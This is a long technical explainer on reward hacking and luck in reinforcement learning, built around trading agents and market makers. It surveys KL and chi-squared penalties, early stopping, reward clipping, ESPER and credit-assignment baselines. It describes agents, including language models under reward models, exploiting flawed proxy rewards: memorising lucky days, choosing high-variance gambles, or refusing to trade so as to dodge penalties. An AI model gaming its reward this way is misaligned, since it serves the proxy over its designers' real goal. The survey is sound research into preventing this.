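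Suppose the history has 2,500 days, and the reference policy tosses a coin each day to decide between buying a share and holding cash. On one day the share jumped 40% after a takeover bid. A policy that always buys on that day, but otherwise matches the reference policy, has a KL divergence from it of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that day. Averaged over the whole history, this is less than 0.0003 nats per day.

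The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 5 percentage points, that policy has a 52% chance of buying on a day when the share rose 0.5%, and a 99.97% chance on the day of the takeover bid. The penalty therefore keeps the agent close to the reference policy on ordinary days but hardly restrains it on the day of the bid, when luck contributes most to the return.

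Choosing among completed track records carries the same danger even if every agent traded live, because the chooser already knows the extreme returns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model describes this case more directly.

### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop training before the true reward begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward increases as its point moves in that direction.

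Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward. While the point is inside the solid, both rewards rise as long as the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. When the point reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may reduce the true reward. Each further face slows the rise in the proxy reward and makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

The designer must set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the maximum rate. If θ is 30°, training stops when the rate falls below half the maximum. Beyond that point, the reward would start to fall under at least one reward function within the permitted angle.

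The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment Karwowski and his colleagues ran. But it is designed for the worst case, so it often stopped optimisation while the true reward was still rising. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments and tended to be smaller for small angles. If the designer sets θ too low, the agent can perform as badly as one trained without the rule.

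This angle cannot be measured directly from a trading history, and it is probably large. Suppose the predictable part of returns makes up 1% of their variance. Its correlation with the recorded returns is then 0.1, which gives an angle of about 84°. Since sin 84° is about 0.995, training would stop almost as soon as the proxy's rate of gain began to slow.

Developers more often stop training when the score on a held-out period peaks. This method doesn't require an angle, but the peak score is biased upwards because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

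### A higher price for rare behaviour

The KL penalty is weak against extreme errors because it grows only with the logarithm of P/Q. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes using the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead, which is the average of P/Q under the trained policy, minus 1. In the first row of the Pareto table, P/Q is ten million for the extreme outputs, so the χ² divergence is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is only 0.15. For errors with a finite variance, the mean reward can rise by at most the standard deviation times √χ². A policy with a χ² divergence of 0.15 could therefore raise the mean reward by at most 0.34 here.

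The penalty can also compare how often the trained policy and the reference policy reach each state and take each action, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choice of action in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose level drifted far outside the healthy range.

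Laidlaw and his colleagues assume that proxy and true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with both gains measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations. If the right-hand side is positive, the trained policy is better than the reference policy. The following table shows the true reward in four of their environments, where higher is better.

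| Training | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

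The χ² penalty did better than the KL penalty in all four, though in the pandemic simulation it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward among those Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess the strength.

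Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a given r. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method. Their method still requires a value for r and gives no protection in states the reference policy never visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that any such penalty also needs a good enough reference policy or proxy reward to produce near-optimal results. In trading, keeping an agent close to an unskilled reference policy does not give it skill.

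When r is 0.1, as in the market example, the penalty in Laidlaw's formula is 0.995 × √χ². The proxy gain in these units can never exceed √χ², so the penalty cancels almost all of it. The factor of 0.995 also appears in the early-stopping rule, because sin θ equals √(1 − r²) when r = cos θ. Both methods therefore keep the agent very close to its starting policy when a recorded return is 99% luck.

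*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that penalties based on Rényi divergences, which include ln(1 + χ²), limit the proxy reward for some heavy-tailed distributions where a KL penalty fails. The guarantee does not cover power laws such as the Pareto distribution, and market returns may have power-law tails.

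### Capping the reward

A simpler remedy is to clip the reward, replacing any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. If the designer caps the Pareto rewards at 10, moving 1% of probability onto errors above 1,000 raises the mean by less than 0.1.

Fu and his colleagues found that a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, but that clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average did not. One likely reason is that the running average rises along with the rewards. After adjusting for length, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained with clipping to those of the starting model in 0% of comparisons. The best method they compared subtracted the score of a reference answer from the reward and passed the result through a smooth curve that levels off at 1. The judge preferred the answers of the model trained this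 way in 70.8% of comparisons.

These experiments used reward models, whose very high scores are often mistakes, whereas a very large gain or loss in trading is real money. Kwa and colleagues use a stock-trading agent to illustrate this drawback of clipping, which removes the agent's incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

Suppose a position gains 1% in 19 months out of 20 and loses 30% in the other. Its average return is −0.55% a month. If the designer clips rewards at ±5%, the average reward is +0.70%, and training favours a position that loses money. The opposite position, which loses 1% in 19 months out of 20 and gains 30% in the other, earns 0.55% a month on average but receives an average reward of −0.70%. Capping only the gains corrects the first error but not the second.

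Clipping also does little to stop an agent from memorising a fixed history. It reduces the reward for memorising the day of the takeover bid, but not the reward for memorising hundreds of ordinary days.

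## Learning from the episodes that paid best

Clipping reduces the influence of extreme returns, but return-conditioned learning increases it by picking out episodes (complete runs of a task) with high returns and copying the actions taken in them. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that the method can fail badly when returns depend on chance, however much data the model has.

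### Asking for a high return

The best-known return-conditioned model is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of neural network as a language model. It trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes. At each step it receives the state and the return the episode went on to earn, and it learns to predict the action taken. After training, the designer enters a high target return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts.

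Suppose action A always pays 1. Action B pays 5 one time in ten and otherwise loses 1, so it loses 0.4 on average. In 1,000 recorded episodes, split evenly between the two, the expected results are:

| Return | Episodes with A | Episodes with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 450 |

In every episode with a return of 5, the agent chose B. A model asked for a return of 5 therefore always chooses B, and loses 0.4 on average. A million episodes would have the same proportions, so more data doesn't help.

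By Bayes' rule, the model's probability of choosing an action is proportional to how often the action occurs in the data times the chance that it produces the target return. The action's average return is not part of the calculation. The model's prediction is correct, since only B can earn 5, but the designer wanted a high average return.

Asking for a return of 1 would work here, but it fails in a similar gambling task that Paster and colleagues built. In their task, one action always pays 1, and one of the two gambles also pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain all three actions equally often, a third of the episodes with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

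### Copying the most profitable trades

A developer who fine-tunes a model on its most profitable trades makes the same mistake without setting a target return. In the example, the best 5% of episodes are the 50 in which B won, so a model that copies them always chooses B.

A milder filter that keeps every profitable episode works better. The agent chose A in 500 of those 550 episodes, and a model that copies them averages 0.87. A model that copies all 1,000 episodes averages 0.3. Performance rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter, as it did when Karwowski and colleagues optimised a flawed reward more strongly.

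A strict filter favours whichever kind of trade has the widest range of outcomes. Suppose half of a fund's trades are cautious, with an average return of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%, and half are speculative, with an average of −0.5% and a standard deviation of 10%. If returns are normally distributed, a trade needs a return of about 12.3% to reach the top 5%. For a cautious trade that is almost six standard deviations above average, so nearly all the selected trades are speculative.

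Keeping every profitable trade has a different weakness. The position described earlier, which gains 1% in 19 months out of 20 and loses 30% in the other, would pass this filter 95% of the time.

### Replacing returns with group averages

Paster and colleagues prove which targets a return-conditioned model can reach reliably, assuming unlimited data and a network large enough to fit it. The model can reliably reach a target only if knowing that an episode reached it does not change the probabilities of the environment's random events. A return of 5 does not meet this condition, because B wins in 10% of all its episodes but in 100% of those with a return of 5.

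An earlier version of the proof used only the latest state and action. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem requires the condition to hold given the episode's whole history. It also requires an agent that remembers this history, though agents without memory worked well in the experiments.

The remedy, which Paster and his colleagues call ESPER, has three steps:

1. A network reads each complete episode and assigns it to a group. A second network uses the group label to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict the environment's next state. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate. The labels then carry information about what the agent did, but not about what happened by chance.
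2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned model trains as before, with the group's average in place of each episode's own return.

In the example, ESPER would ideally put all the A episodes in one group, with an average return of 1, and all the B episodes in another, with an average of −0.4. Even the 50 winning B episodes would then have a value of −0.4, so the highest return the designer can ask for is 1, and the model responds with A.

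The group averages still contain luck if the groups are small. Ten episodes of B have a 1.3% chance of averaging more than 1. Among 100 such groups, the chance that at least one beats A is 72%. Asking for the highest average then selects a lucky group, which is the same problem as choosing the best of many backtests.

### How well ESPER worked

Besides the gambling task, Paster and his colleagues tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games come from a nearly perfect player and half from one that plays only in that column, so some of the wins in the data are lucky. The other game is a simplified version of the puzzle *2048*, in which new tiles appear at random.

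The table compares ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of each action. The scores are average returns over three training runs, using the best target return for ESPER and the Decision Transformer. The highest possible score is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
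| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the return-conditioned model's best result in Connect Four as only 0.2. This is close to the 0.24 reported for a simpler network, so the text and the table may describe different models.

In *2048*, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the return-conditioned model, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the requested returns. In the gambling task, ESPER agents trained with various settings did worse when their group labels helped the third network predict chance events, as the theorem implies.

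Paster and his colleagues warn that ESPER's grouping step may fail without a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves. Training networks against each other is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can produce different groups.

Long episodes make this harder. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) avoids grouping. It estimates how much each new observation changes the predicted return. Where the changes are small, the model conditions only on the reward up to the next unpredictable moment. Where they are large, it copies the recorded driver regardless of return. In a driving simulator, it scored 5.2 points higher than strong alternatives in familiar scenarios and 6.5 points higher in new ones. Most moments in a market are unpredictable, so a trading version would mostly copy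 the recorded trader.

ESPER's protection also depends on the data containing real randomness. In a deterministic environment, the best grouping puts each episode in its own group, and ESPER becomes ordinary return-conditioned learning. On nine data sets from simulated robots, it averaged 64.2 points, compared with 62.7 for the Decision Transformer. A replayed price history is also deterministic, because the same prices follow every time. If the third network memorises them, the group labels can reveal lucky outcomes without improving that network's predictions, so training does not remove that luck.

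### Separating skill from luck

Policy-gradient training uses losing episodes as well as winning ones, so with enough trials it would learn to prefer A. But an agent with few trials needs some way to reduce the noise. The usual baseline, the average return expected from the current state, does not remove the noise from luck that comes later.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) illustrates this with Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even chance of winning, the baseline is 0 and her bad play gets an advantage of 1. After the game, Alice knows how good Megan is. A baseline that includes this knowledge is close to 1, so the advantage is close to 0.

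The information added to the baseline must be independent of the action under evaluation, given what the agent knew when it acted. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the policy update then remains correct on average and that the variance of the advantage estimate cannot increase. Their method learns what information to include by using two networks. The first summarises the episode to help predict the return, and the second learns to predict the action from that summary. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts the action correctly.

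The test was a game where an agent must pick up a key, collect ten apples and then open a door for a reward of 1. The apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, chosen at random for each episode, so their total value varies by 90 and hides the effect of picking up the key. A standard algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while the new method learned the task much faster.

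In a simpler task with adjustable noise, the method did worse than ordinary policy-gradient training when there was almost no noise. The summary still contained a little information about the action, so the baseline removed some of the reward the agent had earned. If the summary reveals the action completely, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) also found that its method for separating skill from luck beat the alternatives when rewards were very noisy, but not when they had no noise.

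Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give an exact way to divide up a return:

return = average return + effects of the agent's actions + effects of chance

The effect of an action is its advantage. The effect of chance is the value of what happened next minus its expected value before it happened. For an agent that chooses A and B equally often in the earlier example, the average return is 0.3 and B has an advantage of −0.7. The two possible results of B are then:

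- Win: 5 = 0.3 − 0.7 + 5.4
- Loss: −1 = 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.6

The win has a large luck term, but the advantage of choosing B is the same whether B wins or loses. Over many trials the luck terms average zero (0.1 × 5.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0).

Pan and Schölkopf estimate all three parts together and use them to train agents on five small arcade games. Including the luck term improved scores in the games with random events and made no difference in the deterministic ones. To calculate this term, they had to train an extra network to model what could happen after each action. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) replaces that network with a less compute-intensive model and extends the method to agents that cannot observe the full state. On 47 Atari games, the extended method performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an established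 algorithm, with 10% of the data.

This decomposition is much harder to estimate in a market, because calculating how much of a 3% rise was luck requires knowing the expected rise, which is what a trader is trying to find out.

### Baselines that know what happened outside

Sometimes the designer knows which events the agent cannot influence. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that sends computing jobs to one of two servers. If several large jobs arrive just after a decision, the queues grow whichever server the agent chose. The researchers therefore give the baseline the full sequence of later jobs. The agent never sees that sequence, so it can still run when the later jobs are unknown.

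This leaves the update correct on average because the baseline is the same for every action at a given moment, and raising all the actions' scores equally favours none of them. In the server task, the variance of the policy updates was 50 times lower than with a standard baseline, and the reward in tests was 33% higher. (GRPO, a method for training language models, also removes shared luck, by comparing several answers to the same question.)

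Trading suits this approach if the agent's orders are small enough to barely move prices, because the designer can then use the recorded prices to calculate what any other order would have earned. *Financial Trading as a Game* (2018) does this for an agent that can buy, sell short or stay out of the market. If buying earned 10, selling short would have lost 10 and staying out would have earned 0, before costs. The agent learns from all three results at every step. The same calculation can help Q-learning traders that abandon a good action after bad luck.

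Suppose an account already holds shares whose daily change in value has a standard deviation of $100. Each day the agent can add a separate bet with an expected profit of $1 and a standard deviation of $10. If the reward is the change in the whole account, the agent needs about 40,400 independent bets to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. If the designer subtracts what the account would have earned without the bet, the agent needs only 400. No baseline can remove the remaining $10 of noise, because it comes from the bet itself.

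Calculating what an untaken action would have earned is safe for one step. Over several steps, the result depends on what the agent would have done next, and assuming the best later decisions credits the agent with foresight it won't have. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) gives an example with three items, where the agent can accept only one and must decide on each before seeing its value. The first item's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the other two range from 0 to 0.9 in the same way. The agent should take the first, which averages 0.5, while each of the others averages 0.45. But a planner that knows the values in advance can always take the better of the last two, which averages 0.6, so training on its results teaches the agent to reject the first item.

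The assumption that orders don't move prices also fails for a larger trader. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests agents on fixed price paths and in a simulated auction with five other traders, where buying and selling move the price and the effect fades gradually. The auction can expose strategies that look profitable on fixed paths only because those paths ignore the agent's effect on prices.

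### Less noise, same history

Even with an exact baseline, an agent can memorise a fixed price history. In the factory fire example, the designer can calculate what every action on 3 March would have earned, so an agent that recognises the date learns to bet against the share sooner than it would from its own trials. The baseline removes the noise from trying one action at a time, but the recorded price still includes luck.

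Training on new histories is a better protection. In experiments with simulated robots, Mao and colleagues trained some agents on ten fixed sequences of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and others on a new sequence each time. Both groups used baselines that accounted for the disturbances, but the agents trained on new sequences eventually did better on 100 sequences that neither group had seen.

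## A market maker rewarded for profit

A baseline removes luck from the training update but leaves the reward unchanged. Researchers working on market making have changed the reward. A market maker continually offers to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher price, so that other traders always have someone to trade with. Its designers want it to earn the gap between the two prices. But it usually holds some of the security between trades, and if the price rises, it makes money whether or not it predicted the rise.

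In *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues trained market makers using their full profit as the reward, then tested two rewards that gave less weight to gains from holding stock.

### Two sources of profit

An exchange lists unfilled orders in an order book. Spooner and colleagues give this example:

| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
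| 101.00 | | 12 |
| 100.50 | | 13 |
| 100.00 | 35 | |
| 99.75 | 3 | |
| 99.50 | 11 | |

If the highest price a buyer offers is 100.00 and the lowest price a seller accepts is 100.50, the spread is the difference, 0.50, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them, 100.25. A market maker that buys 100 shares at 100.00 and sells 100 at 100.50 earns 50. If only the purchase goes through, it holds an inventory of 100 shares. Its inventory is negative if it has sold more than it bought.

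The profit in each step has two parts:

profit = spread capture + inventory × change in mid-price

Spread capture is the number of shares traded times the distance between the trade price and the mid-price. Buying at 100.00 when the mid-price is 100.25 captures 0.25 per share.

The second part can easily be larger than the first. The agents in this experiment traded 1,000 shares per order and could hold up to 10,000. At the prices above, buying and selling 1,000 shares earns 500, but a 0.50 move in the mid-price changes the value of a full inventory by 5,000.

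### One step under three rewards

The first reward is plain profit. Symmetric dampening subtracts a fixed share, η, of the inventory term, whether that term is a gain or a loss. Asymmetric dampening subtracts the share only when the term is a gain.

Suppose an agent holds 400 shares throughout a step and earns 50 by buying and selling another 100. The mid-price rises or falls by 0.25, so the inventory gains or loses 100. With η = 0.6, the rewards are:

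| Reward | Price rises | Price falls | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain profit | 150 | −50 | 50 |
| Symmetrically dampened | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Asymmetrically dampened | 90 | −50 | 20 |

The averages assume that a rise and a fall are equally likely. An agent with no inventory would receive 50 under any of the three rewards. Plain profit and symmetric dampening therefore give the agent no reason to sell its 400 shares, while under asymmetric dampening it would receive 30 more on average if it held none.

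If price moves are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the average of the gains, counting each loss as zero, is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.4 standard deviations. The average cost of asymmetric dampening is therefore

0.4 × η × standard deviation of the inventory's change in value.

This standard deviation is proportional to both inventory size and price volatility, so asymmetric dampening works as an inventory penalty that increases automatically in a volatile market.

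The penalty also depends on how often the agent receives a reward. If a day has 100 steps with independent price moves, each step has a tenth of the day's standard deviation, but the agent incurs the penalty 100 times. The total is ten times what it would be with one reward a day. A value of η that is mild in one simulator can therefore be severe in another that gives rewards more often.

### Results on ten securities

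Spooner and his colleagues reconstructed the order books of ten securities from records of orders and trades between January and August 2010. The agents trained on about 120 days of data and were tested on 40 later days. They learned with SARSA, an on-policy method that estimates the value of each action. They also used eligibility traces, which pass each reward back to a series of recent decisions.

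In the comparison of rewards, the agents observed only their inventory and how far their own quotes were from the mid-price. They therefore had very little information for predicting prices, and their inventory profits probably came mostly from luck or from a lasting drift in the price. Training lasted 1,000 simulated days, so each real day came up about eight times, and the agents could learn whatever drift those days contained.

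The table shows the average daily profit on the test days, plus or minus its standard deviation. To make the securities comparable, the researchers divided profit by the average spread. The figures are in tens of thousands of spreads.

| Security | Plain profit | Symmetric, η = 0.6 | Asymmetric, η = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniCredit | 4.3 ± 42.8 | 12.4 ± 143.5 | 0.1 ± 2.2 |
| Generali | 9.1 ± 37.8 | 9.1 ± 68.4 | −0.1 ± 1.0 |
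| GlaxoSmithKline | 13.5 ± 29.9 | 30.0 ± 135.9 | 9.6 ± 10.7 |
| HSBC | −12.5 ± 155.3 | −11.8 ± 214.2 | 13.9 ± 10.6 |
| ING | −11.0 ± 343.3 | 90.1 ± 446.1 | −6.7 ± 68.8 |
| Legal & General | 2.5 ± 37.2 | 5.5 ± 119.9 | 4.1 ± 7.7 |
| London Stock Exchange | 5.9 ± 18.6 | 8.6 ± 27.2 | 1.2 ± 1.8 |
| Nokia | −10.1 ± 52.1 | −4.4 ± 84.9 | 0.5 ± 3.3 |
| Santander | 39.6 ± 255.7 | 27.4 ± 155.9 | 5.8 ± 13.2 |
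| Vodafone | 6.7 ± 37.3 | 8.9 ± 93.1 | 9.6 ± 6.9 |

Compared with plain profit, asymmetric dampening reduced the standard deviation of profit for all ten securities, by a factor of about 3 to 36. It raised the average profit for five securities and lowered it for the other five. If the 40 test days are treated as independent, the t-statistic of the average profit reached 2 for two securities under plain profit and six under asymmetric dampening.

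Symmetric dampening made profits more variable for nine of the ten securities. A likely reason is that it reduces the penalty for losses on inventory without encouraging the agent to reduce its position. The higher averages under symmetric dampening are weak evidence of an improvement. ING's average of 90, for example, has a standard error of about 70.

Spooner and colleagues compared inventories at different values of η only for HSBC. Without dampening, the agent held large positions that tended to stay on one side of the market. When η passed about 0.1, it switched to positions close to zero, and its rewards during training became steadier.

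The paper reports inventories for all ten securities only for its final agent, which combined asymmetric dampening with more information about the market. The average size of that agent's position, long or short, ranged from 1 to 229 shares, compared with 205 to 3,021 for a simple strategy that always quoted at the same distance from the mid-price. The final agent made money on seven securities, broke even on one and lost money on two.

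Some of this steadiness may come from inactivity. For UniCredit, the final agent's average position was one share, although each order was for 1,000. It must have traded very little or closed its positions almost immediately, and its average profit was close to zero.

The simulator replayed recorded order books, so the agents' orders could not move the market. The researchers considered the orders too small for this to matter. They left fees and delays for later work.

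### Other ways to penalise inventory

An agent can also learn to bet on the market's direction when the market is fully simulated. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (2019), the agent learned to hold a positive inventory when prices drifted upwards and a negative one when they drifted downwards. Each of three penalties reduced its inventory and the variation in its inventory profit.

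In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) penalise the agent by a fixed amount for each share it holds. They report that this makes profits less variable but lowers the expected profit. Some of the other traders in their simulator respond to imbalances in the order book, so the agent's orders can affect the market. The trained agent's average inventory stayed close to zero, which suggests that it made money by quoting prices to both buy and sell.

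Other researchers have modified asymmetric dampening. *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) removes all unrealised gains from the reward and adds half the spread for every order filled. Guo, Lin and Huang (2023), in *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books*, dampen all gains, including those from the spread, but add spread capture as a separate term. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the inventory. Their best agent made more money than the alternatives on three Shenzhen stocks over 11 test days. They did not remove the parts of the reward one at a time, so the result does not show which parts helped.

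The doctoral thesis *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) compared several rewards in a simulated market. The agent competed with two simple market makers for orders from 50 investors, who bought or sold at random and always chose the cheapest quote. All the rewards subtracted the cost of selling off inventory. The adaptive penalty in the table allows the agent to hold more stock when it has more cash.

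| Reward | Average account value (start = 100) | Average inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain profit | 124 | – |
| Plain profit, mild adaptive penalty | 128 | −183 |
| Asymmetrically dampened, η = 0.1 | 117 | 2,975 |
| Spread capture, fixed inventory penalty | 101 | −32 |
| Spread capture only | 83 | 16,569 |

The thesis calls the last reward "PnL", short for profit and loss, but it leaves out changes in the value of the inventory. It is therefore the same as symmetric dampening with η = 1. Under this reward, a fall in the price costs the agent nothing, while selling its inventory does cost something, so the agent has an incentive to keep a huge position. (The thesis also lists a return of −0.53% for this agent, which doesn't fit its average account value.)

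In this simulation, the agent rewarded for plain profit did better than the one trained with asymmetric dampening, though its inventory fluctuated widely. The market may have been unusually easy, because its investors traded at random and had no inside knowledge to use against a market maker. Asymmetric dampening controlled inventory poorly, but Fernández Vicente tested only η = 0.1, which may have been too weak for the simulator's step length.

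When Fernández Vicente made the adaptive penalty 500 times stronger, the agent did no better, ending with almost exactly as much money as it started with.

### Learning not to trade

A market maker penalised for holding inventory can most easily avoid the penalty by not trading. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) describes this problem in JaxMARL-HFT, a simulator that replays recorded orders. In three training runs by the simulator's developers, the market maker chose not to trade between 61.1% and 97.7% of the time. The developers attributed this partly to the inventory penalty, which is smallest when the agent holds nothing.

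Lejmi removed the option not to trade, but the agent then mostly quoted prices so far from the market that nobody accepted them.

Another possible cause, besides the penalty, is that quoting can lose money on average in recorded markets, because traders who know more about where the price is going often accept the market maker's offers. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), an agent trained without a penalty repeatedly earned a reward of zero, while one trained with a penalty for high inventory and low cash earned more.

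Lejmi moved inventory control from the reward to the simulator, which caps inventory and stops the agent's losses at a fixed limit. The agent therefore gains no reward merely for holding less than the maximum. On prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events, the redesigned agent quoted more often and lost less than the original. Lejmi changed the agent's observations and actions at the same time, so the improvement may not come from the new limits. Lejmi trained each version only once, and none made money on average.

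### When the agent can predict prices

Spooner and his colleagues note that an advanced market maker may hold inventory deliberately to profit from a clear trend. Asymmetric dampening penalises this too, because the reward doesn't depend on why the agent held the stock.

Suppose the value of a position changes by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of $100 per step, and the agent predicts the direction correctly 60% of the time. The position then earns about $25 a step on average. With η = 0.6, asymmetric dampening removes about $32 of that step's reward on average, so the average reward is −$7 and training discourages the position even though it makes money.

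To receive a positive average reward for such a position, the agent must be right more than 64% of the time. With η = 0.1, 51.7% would be enough. The designer's choice of η therefore sets a minimum level of forecasting skill. Weak forecasts are the hardest to distinguish from luck, so a low minimum may do more good than harm. But the minimum applies to each step separately. If a good daily forecast comes true gradually over hundreds of short steps, the expected gain in each step is small compared with the noise, and holding the position may earn a negative average reward at every step.

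Giving each task its own reward might avoid some of this conflict. Lejmi also divided the market maker into two agents, one that quotes prices and one that decides when to reduce the inventory. The quoting agent's reward includes a penalty based on how the mid-price moves after each trade, which helps to identify trades with better-informed counterparties. Dividing the work did badly on its own. Adding the penalty and changing how the two agents shared the profit improved the results considerably, but the pair still did not make money on average.

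## A hedging agent that bets on market drift

Spooner and colleagues' dampened profit rewards discourage a market maker from holding stock. A hedging agent has to hold stock to offset a risk it already carries, so penalising its whole holding would also penalise the hedge. But its reward can lead it to hold more than the hedge requires. In *Deep Hedging*, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) kept the reward unchanged and altered the simulated prices on which the agent trains.

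### Hedging an option

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. If a bank sells a call with a strike of $100 and the share ends at $112, the bank owes $12. If the share ends below $100, the bank owes nothing. To reduce its risk, the bank can hold some of the shares itself as a hedge, an offsetting position that gains value when a price rise increases the bank's debt.

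The classical method is delta hedging. An option's delta is the change in its value when the share price rises by $1. If delta is 0.5, the bank holds half a share for each option sold and adjusts the holding as delta changes. This removes the risk completely in the Black–Scholes model, where volatility is constant and trading is continuous and free, but not in real markets.

Deep hedging, which Buehler and other co-authors introduced in 2019, trains a neural network to choose the holding instead. The network trades along many simulated price paths until the option expires, and training improves a score based on its final profits and losses, after trading costs. If profits are normally distributed, one common choice, the entropic score, equals

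score = average profit − (λ/2) × variance of profit,

where λ sets how strongly the score penalises risk.

### A hedge plus a bet

Drift is the average rate at which a price rises. Suppose the option's value moves by $0.50 for every $1 move in the share, and the share rises by $5 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20. An agent that holds h shares has a net position of h − 0.5 shares, so over a year the drift and risk contribute

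5 × (h − 0.5) − (λ/2) × 400 × (h − 0.5)²

to its score. The best holding is h = 0.5 + 5/(400λ). With λ = 0.05, that is 0.75 shares, of which 0.5 are the hedge and 0.25 are a bet that the share will rise. The size of the bet doesn't depend on the option, and an agent that had sold no option would buy the same 0.25 shares.

The bet is a form of statistical arbitrage, a strategy that needs no starting capital and makes money on average but, unlike ordinary arbitrage, can lose money. Buehler and colleagues show that if trading is free, the policy with the best entropic score is the sum of a hedge and the best statistical arbitrage strategy. They point out that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years, so a network could learn from that period that holding the index and selling put options, which pay out when prices fall, is a winning strategy.

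Such profits can be real. A companion paper, *Deep Hedging: Learning Risk-Neutral Implied Volatility Dynamics* (2021), accepts that sellers of puts earn money on average for bearing risk, but argues that the network relies too heavily on the estimated size of these returns and on their persistence.

### How uncertain the drift is

If yearly volatility is 20%, an estimate of the yearly drift from ten years of prices has a standard error of 20% / √10, or about 6.3 percentage points. If the estimate is 5%, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −7% to 17%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 400 years of prices.

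Recording prices more often doesn't improve the estimate of drift, because the average logarithmic return over a period depends only on the first and last price. More frequent prices do help in estimating volatility, and if volatility is constant, ten years of daily returns determine it to within about 0.3 percentage points. The hedge depends mainly on volatility and the bet on drift, so the same price history can support the hedge well even though it gives almost no support for the bet.

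Simulating more paths doesn't help either. All the paths share the drift that the designers estimated from one history, so the error in that estimate doesn't average out.

In the example above, a bet sized by an estimated drift changes the true yearly score, on average over possible histories, by

(true drift² − standard error²) / (2 × λ × variance).

If the true drift is $5 and the standard error is $6.3, this is about −$0.4. The agent would do better not to bet on the drift, even though the share does rise on average.

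### Reweighting the paths

Buehler and colleagues' remedy has four steps:

1. Fit a market simulator to historical data and generate many price paths.
2. Train a network to trade on these paths with no option to hedge. This gives the best statistical arbitrage strategy.
3. Give each path a weight, which is smaller the more that strategy gained on it.
4. Train the hedging network on the weighted paths.

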